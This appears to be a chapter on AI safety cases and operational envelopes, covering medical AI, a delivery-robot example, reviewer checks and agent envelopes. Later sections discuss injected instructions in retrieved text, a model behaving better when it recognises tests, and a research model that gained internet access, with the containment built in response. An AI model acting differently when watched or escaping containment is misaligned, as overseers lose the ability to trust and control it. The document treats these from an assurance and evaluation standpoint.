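If a system works well for some patients and badly for others, its developer can withhold it from everyone until it improves, release it for everyone, or release it only for those it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend the last option, selective deployment, in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*. Their examples are breast cancer and melanoma, where the training data include few patients from some groups. They argue that withholding a system from everyone would lead to deaths among the patients it serves well, while using it on the others could harm them. They accept excluding patients only temporarily, and only where including them would do harm. They say excluded patients should get an honest explanation and extra services, and developers should urgently collect the missing data.

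The case for excluding a group is strong when the harm to that group is well established. Withholding a working test from other patients would not help the excluded group. But the relevant comparison is between the excluded group's care with the system and its care without it. A tool can be less accurate for one group than for another and still be better than what that group has now. DermaSensor caught 10 of 12 melanomas and severely atypical moles in people with the three darker skin types, while their primary care doctors caught 8. Excluding these patients because the device does better on pale skin could have left them worse off.

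Twelve lesions are too few to be sure of that, and the photograph study points the other way for one of the three skin types, though based on only two lesions. This problem is common in selective deployment because the groups considered for exclusion are the ones with little data, so the developer often can't tell whether the system would help or harm them. Excluding the groups that did badly will leave out some by chance, as happened to women with aspirin.

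Excluding a group of patients from a device's approved use can also make it less likely that anyone will learn whether the device works for them. An FDA advisory panel unanimously wanted studies of skin devices to include all skin types. It was willing to let companies fill gaps after a device went on sale, but worried that they might lose the motivation to collect data from people with darker skin. Some members wanted the FDA to require these follow-up studies. A company that can already sell to most of the market has little to gain from an expensive trial in a small group, and patients who never use the device generate no data about it.

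People outside the envelope may also be affected. In one study of photographs, doctors correctly dismissed 32% of harmless lesions when they had DermaSensor's output, compared with 44% without it. Dismissing fewer harmless lesions means more referrals, and if those fill dermatologists' appointments, a 35-year-old with a melanoma may wait longer because of a device that isn't meant for her. Anyone weighing selective deployment has to count that delay, even though a trial of the device will never measure it.

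Excluding people by age is easy because a doctor can read it from the record. Skin type is partly a matter of judgement, so two doctors may disagree about whether the same patient is excluded. The reason for an exclusion also matters to the people it affects. Telling them there are too few cases to know is a promise to collect more, but telling them the device fails in patients like them claims a finding that seven lesions can't support.

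Collecting enough high-risk lesions from people under 40 would be manageable for DermaSensor. At the rate seen in the trial, finding 29 would take about 860 suspicious lesions from that age group. DERM-SUCCESS had 1,579 lesions in total.

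## Making and reviewing the argument in a safety case

A safety case has to combine the test results, the boundary and the monitoring into one argument that an outsider can check. Engineers usually build it from claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them create only the appearance of assurance. The safety case for an envelope drawn after testing can easily have this fault when its evidence is a long list of clean runs.

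### From the top claim down

Suppose the delivery robot fails its 500-run test, and the developer traces the failures to software that steers too close to kerbs. The developer corrects the software, draws a new envelope of dry pavement in daylight, and registers a new plan. The corrected robot fails once in 500 new runs, which is a pass. The top claim of its safety case could be "With software 5.0 and an attendant beside it, the robot is safe enough to deliver parcels on dry pavement in daylight." To support this claim, the developer has to establish six narrower ones.

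1. A failure rate below 1% is acceptable, given the harm a failure could do and the attendant's ability to prevent it.
2. The developer fixed the envelope on 3 August, and two people with the same readings will agree on what is inside it.
3. The runs that support the failure rate all took place after that date and influenced neither the software nor the boundary.
4. The robot failed once in 500 of these runs, so its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
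5. The robot stays inside the envelope, or stops safely when it can't, and undetected exits are rare enough to keep the overall failure rate acceptable.
6. A change to the software, the sensors, the boundary or the area served reopens the top claim.

Developers often skip the claim about harm because they have already agreed on what the robot should do. But a robot that delivers every parcel on time by forcing people off the pavement could still meet its specification. Heidy Khlaaf makes this point about AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explaining that in safety engineering, a system that does what its designers intended may still be unsafe because the intended behaviour can itself harm people.

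Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, name two kinds of claim that depend on an envelope. A constrained claim is that a system is safe under stated conditions. In their example, the system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. An envelope-constrained claim adds that the system will detect when it has left the envelope and move to a safe state, for example by halting or handing over to a person. The robot's developer needs the second kind because a run can start in sunshine and finish in rain.

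Their sample wording for an envelope-constrained claim includes the phrase "validated failure envelope". A developer could use that phrase for an envelope drawn around old results, so the claim should also give the date of the boundary, the tolerated failure rate and the data used to test it. The review by Lee and colleagues suggests that many safety cases lack this information. It found that many don't specify whether their evidence is independent or recent, and that at most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring during use. Lee and colleagues propose that every safety case declare its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the events that require a new validation.

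### A record of every boundary

A reviewer cannot easily tell from a finished report whether the evidence came after the boundary, as the developer claims. The developer should therefore keep a provenance record that lists each version of the boundary, what prompted it, and which results anyone involved had already seen. This is the robot's record, with invented details.

| Version and date | Boundary | What prompted it | Results already seen | Evidence since then |
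|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 January | All 40 conditions | Sales forecast and design review | None | 2,000 runs, 80 failures |
| 1.0, 20 May | The five conditions with no failures | The 2,000 runs | 2,000 runs | Second failure on run 50. Not approved. |
| 2.0, 3 August | Dry pavement in daylight, at all five speeds | Braking tests, and the kerb fault found in June | 2,050 runs | 500 runs, one failure. Approved with attendants. |
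| 2.1, 5 October | As 2.0, but daylight starts at 800 lux instead of 1,000 | Requests for later deliveries | 2,550 runs | None. Not approved. |

The 500 runs are not enough to approve version 2.1, even though it looks like a small adjustment. None of them started between 800 and 999 lux, because that range counted as dusk under version 2.0. The developer can keep using version 2.0 while testing the extra conditions.

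The entry for results already seen has to include informal looks, such as an engineer watching a few videos without running an analysis. If nobody can establish what the author of a limit had seen, a reviewer should assume that the author had seen everything recorded by the date the limit was set. The record takes little effort to keep as the work goes along. Someone who reconstructs it a year later will probably remember a tidier history than what happened, so each entry should be made in a system that dates it automatically.

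### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer who had only the original 2,000 runs might write, "Testing has shown that the robot is safe within its operating envelope, where it completed 250 runs without a failure." The numbers are correct, but readers will take the sentence to mean that the failure rate is low. The table gives a less misleading version for each level of evidence. The claims without new runs are about the original robot and its five conditions, and the others are about the corrected robot on dry pavement in daylight.

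| Evidence | Honest claim |
|---|---|
| No new data | "We chose these five conditions because the robot had no failures in them. We don't yet know its failure rate there. Across all 40 conditions, it failed on 4% of runs." |
| The same data, with a corrected bound | "Allowing for every set of conditions we could have chosen, the robot fails on at most 11.6% of runs in these five, with 95% confidence." |
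| A held-out test | "We fixed the envelope on 3 August. In 500 later runs the robot failed once, so it fails on fewer than 1% of runs, with 95% confidence." |
| Sequential evidence from the field | "In 4,609 attended deliveries since release, the robot has not failed. With 97.5% confidence, its failure rate was not 0.1% or more throughout that period." |

The 4% failure rate in the claim without new data is useful because nobody selected the 40 conditions by their results. It gives an upper confidence bound of about 4.8% for the average across all 40. That figure is a better guide to the five chosen conditions than the 250 clean runs, although it isn't a bound for them. The field claim uses the threshold from the staged release plan and is worded to allow for a possible change in the failure rate during the period.

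The developer can decide what a claim justifies by multiplying the bound by the number of planned runs. Over 1,000 deliveries, the corrected bound allows for 116 failures, the held-out test for ten and the field evidence for one. Whether ten failures are acceptable depends on what happens in each.

| Evidence | A failure damages a parcel | A failure can injure someone | A failure can kill someone |
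|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | Small trial with attendants | Closed site | Closed site with nobody in reach |
| Corrected bound | Normal service, if the bound is below the tolerated rate | Small trial with attendants, if the bound is low enough | Closed site with nobody in reach |
| Held-out test | Normal service | Service with attendants and a limit on the number of runs | Small trial with a trained person ready to take over |
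| Field evidence | Normal service | Service without attendants, expanded in stages | Expansion in stages, if evidence about the design and about less serious failures also supports it |

These uses are a matter of judgement, and a regulator could reasonably be stricter. As with driverless cars, no practical test can show directly that deaths are rare enough, so the developer has to combine tests of more common failures with physical limits, such as making a robot too light and slow to do much damage.

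A corrected bound can support a stronger claim than the robot example suggests when there is plenty of data and there are few candidates, as with the hospital's scans.

### The reviewer's questions

Reviewers have limited time, so they should start with the questions whose answers could make the rest of the review unnecessary. For instance, if nobody can say what is inside the envelope, there is no point in checking the statistics.

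| Question | A bad answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What failure rate do you claim, and why is it acceptable? | "The robot is safe on approved routes." | The top claim and the hazard analysis |
| Can two people agree on which cases are inside? | "Our operators know where it works." | The membership rule, and a sample of cases that two people classified separately |
| When did you write each limit, and what had you seen by then? | "The limits reflect engineering judgement." | The provenance record and the dated files behind it |
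| What would you have excluded if the failures had occurred elsewhere? | "We tested only one envelope." | The list of candidate envelopes, or the rule that produced the boundary |
| Which data tested the envelope, and who had access to them? | "The software never trained on them." | The registered plan, dated run logs and the access log |
| Do the reported failures match the logs? | "We removed a few invalid runs." | The raw logs, checked against the plan's rule for unusable runs |
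| How often does the system leave the envelope unnoticed? | "The monitor has recorded no exits." | An audit of randomly chosen trips against an independent source |
| How much of the work does the envelope cover, and who does the rest? | "Customers seldom need anything else." | Order records, including refusals and overrides |
| What would reopen the claim, and who can stop the service? | "We review the safety case every year." | The list of triggers, the change log and a named person |

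An answer to a reviewer's question can be true but inadequate. The software may never have trained on the test data, but those data could still have influenced where the boundary was drawn. The monitor may have recorded no exits from the envelope because it can't detect them. Reviewers should therefore ask for the document that supports each answer and check a sample from it. Tracing 20 runs from the raw logs to the final count will often reveal more than rereading the argument.

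A developer who can't show when the boundary was drawn may still have a safe robot, and can repair the argument by freezing the boundary now and testing it on new runs. The reviewer can allow limited use with attendants in the meantime. But the reviewer shouldn't accept a better explanation of why the boundary makes sense in place of the missing date, since a good explanation is possible for almost any boundary.

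### Looking for reasons to believe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. The best-known example in safety cases is the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case, which BAE Systems had completed not long before the accident, had missed the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

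In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task itself encourages this bias. People who set out to show a system is safe concentrate on evidence that it is, while people who set out to show it is unsafe find different evidence and interpret the same evidence differently. She therefore wants analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm.

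Drawing the envelope after testing makes the bias worse, because the boundary has already removed most of the unfavourable results. Someone who reads only about the five clean conditions will see no reason to doubt the case. The safety case should therefore include the results from outside the envelope, and at least one person should have the job of arguing against approval. For the robot, that person could look for the worst-performing group of runs inside the envelope, then check the finding on new runs, since a group selected for its poor results may also have performed badly by chance.

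Independent review helps only if the reviewers examine the evidence. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had supported it without reading BAE Systems' reports. A developer also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, who may hope to be hired again. A regulator can reduce that pressure by choosing the reviewer or publishing the review along with the developer's replies.

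The other remedy is to record doubts and keep them in the safety case until someone settles them. One entry for the robot might read: "All 500 runs took place between August and October, so we have no evidence about frost. Owner: test manager. Until we have winter runs, the robots stop when the ground temperature falls below 3°C." Richard and colleagues similarly propose giving each remaining uncertainty an owner and a condition on which the approval expires. Such an entry is more useful than a general statement that testing has limits, because somebody has to act on it. Reviewers should be more concerned about a safety case that records no doubts than about one that records many.

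### Envelopes for language models and agents

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed extending the ODD to AI systems because general models have too many possible uses for their safety to be evaluated without a defined envelope. Several papers from 2026 develop similar ideas for agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and to act through software tools or machines.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an agent operational envelope with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. For example, an agent that checks a bank's transactions may flag suspicious ones and file reports, but may not approve loans. The envelope comes from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles and regulations. Software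 generates test scenarios from the same ontology, and an agent that passes at least 95% of them gets a certificate tied to that version of the code, model and ontology.

This envelope comes from written rules, so it isn't post hoc, but nobody has yet shown that an agent is safe inside it. The pilot study compared four ways of generating scenarios, using 125 regulatory requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around invented types of customer. Two simpler methods covered 41% and 45%, but their differences from the ontology-based scenarios could have been due to chance. Any regulation missing from the ontology will also be missing from the boundary and the tests. Tuan, whose company develops the platform, and Sanyal acknowledge this. They also report that no agent in the pilot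 met the 95% mark.

Meeting the 95% mark would be weak evidence in any case. The pilot's test suites had 30 scenarios each, so an agent could fail one scenario and still meet the mark. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real work, one failure in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an agent's ODD as a certified set of states of the world. These include the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the time of day, who has authority and what social rules apply. Inside the ODD, a second limit controls which tools the agent may use and how long it may act before a check. In their example of a care robot, one layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, the next checks that the world is within the ODD, and the last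 controls the robot's movements. If each layer does its job on at least 99% of tasks, all three do so on at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%

of tasks, even if their failures are related. The paper is a position paper with illustrative numbers, so it doesn't test a boundary on new data. Richard and colleagues don't either. From a review of 240 documented testing practices, they conclude that testers can't currently support broad claims about military agents, but could support narrower ones as methods mature. One is that an agent can be trusted in a "bounded mission envelope", meaning a particular role and context.

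The method for the delivery robot can still be a starting point. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Its envelope could cover orders under £100 from logged-in customers, with the agent able to access only the order record and the refund tool. Software can check these conditions before the agent acts and block larger refunds. The shop registers the envelope and the definition of a failure, then tests the agent on randomly chosen new requests while staff approve each refund. Testing this agent is harder than testing a robot for several reasons.

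Some of the conditions an agent will meet cannot be listed in advance. The price of an order is easy to check, but a customer's message could contain anything. An agent that searches for information also chooses part of its own input, and Richard and colleagues point out that text it retrieves can act as an instruction. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A developer who listed languages, amounts and customer types might not have thought of accents. Limiting what the agent can do is therefore safer than trying to list what people may write. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits enforced by the surrounding software from a model's own tendency to refuse, which is harder to verify.

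Richard and colleagues also doubt how far the ODD transfers to military command, because an enemy tries to create the conditions in which the agent fails. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem. Even if it fails on only 0.1% of ordinary requests, a fraudster who finds a sentence that works can send it 10,000 times. A low failure rate among ordinary customers doesn't protect against this, so the safety case needs a separate claim about attacks, supported by tests in which people tried hard to deceive the agent.

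An agent may take 50 steps to finish one task, and each step depends on the ones before it. A hundred tasks therefore provide roughly a hundred pieces of evidence, even if they include 5,000 steps. If the agent remembers earlier tasks, the tasks aren't independent either. Developers often use another model to judge the runs, but Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, so the shop should check the actual refunds.

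Users will change their behaviour. Customers will learn which complaints lead to a refund, and staff who have approved 500 correct refunds will check the next one less carefully. According to Richard and colleagues, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so the shop can't tell from a high approval rate which has happened. It could occasionally insert a wrong refund and count how often staff reject it.

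Bensalem and colleagues state that developers must re-estimate failure rates from new runs after changing the model. Suppose the shop updates its agent every two weeks and divides a 5% error allowance equally among the year's 26 versions. Each version then needs 623 tasks without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 1%, compared with 299 if one version used the whole allowance. Software can work through that many tasks quickly, but the shop also needs enough new requests and people to judge them.

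An AI system can change without an update that the shop controls. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's supplier may alter it without notice. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with a lasting memory can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has changed its software. Freezing the memory would restore the tested system, but it could remove the reason for using the agent. If the agent doesn't need its memory between tasks, the shop can clear it after each one. Otherwise, the shop should give the test evidence an expiry date and keep testing a sample of tasks.

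A model may behave better when its situation looks like a test. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests and on 2% of all others, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Its failure rate will be about 0.2% in testing and 2% in use. Running more tests or keeping the data from the developer won't correct this, because the error comes from the difference between tests and real work. The shop can reduce the error by testing with real requests and holding the agent's refunds for approval in a way the agent can't detect. After release, it can audit randomly chosen refunds and compare the failure rate with the test result.

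### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has started to use safety cases for its own models. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The document calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

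OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next.

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale |

Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the terms of the robot's safety case, these measures support the claim that the system stays inside its envelope. The continual tests are a sensible way to look for undetected exits. But if the testing models search less hard than a model trying to escape would, a search that finds nothing may be falsely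 reassuring.

Each move to a new stage also widens the envelope, as it did in the delivery robot's staged release. Months of safe use by employees are good evidence about people who mostly want the model to behave well, but much weaker evidence about members of the public who will try to misuse it. The review before release therefore needs tests designed for those users, with a pass mark that OpenAI sets before seeing the results.
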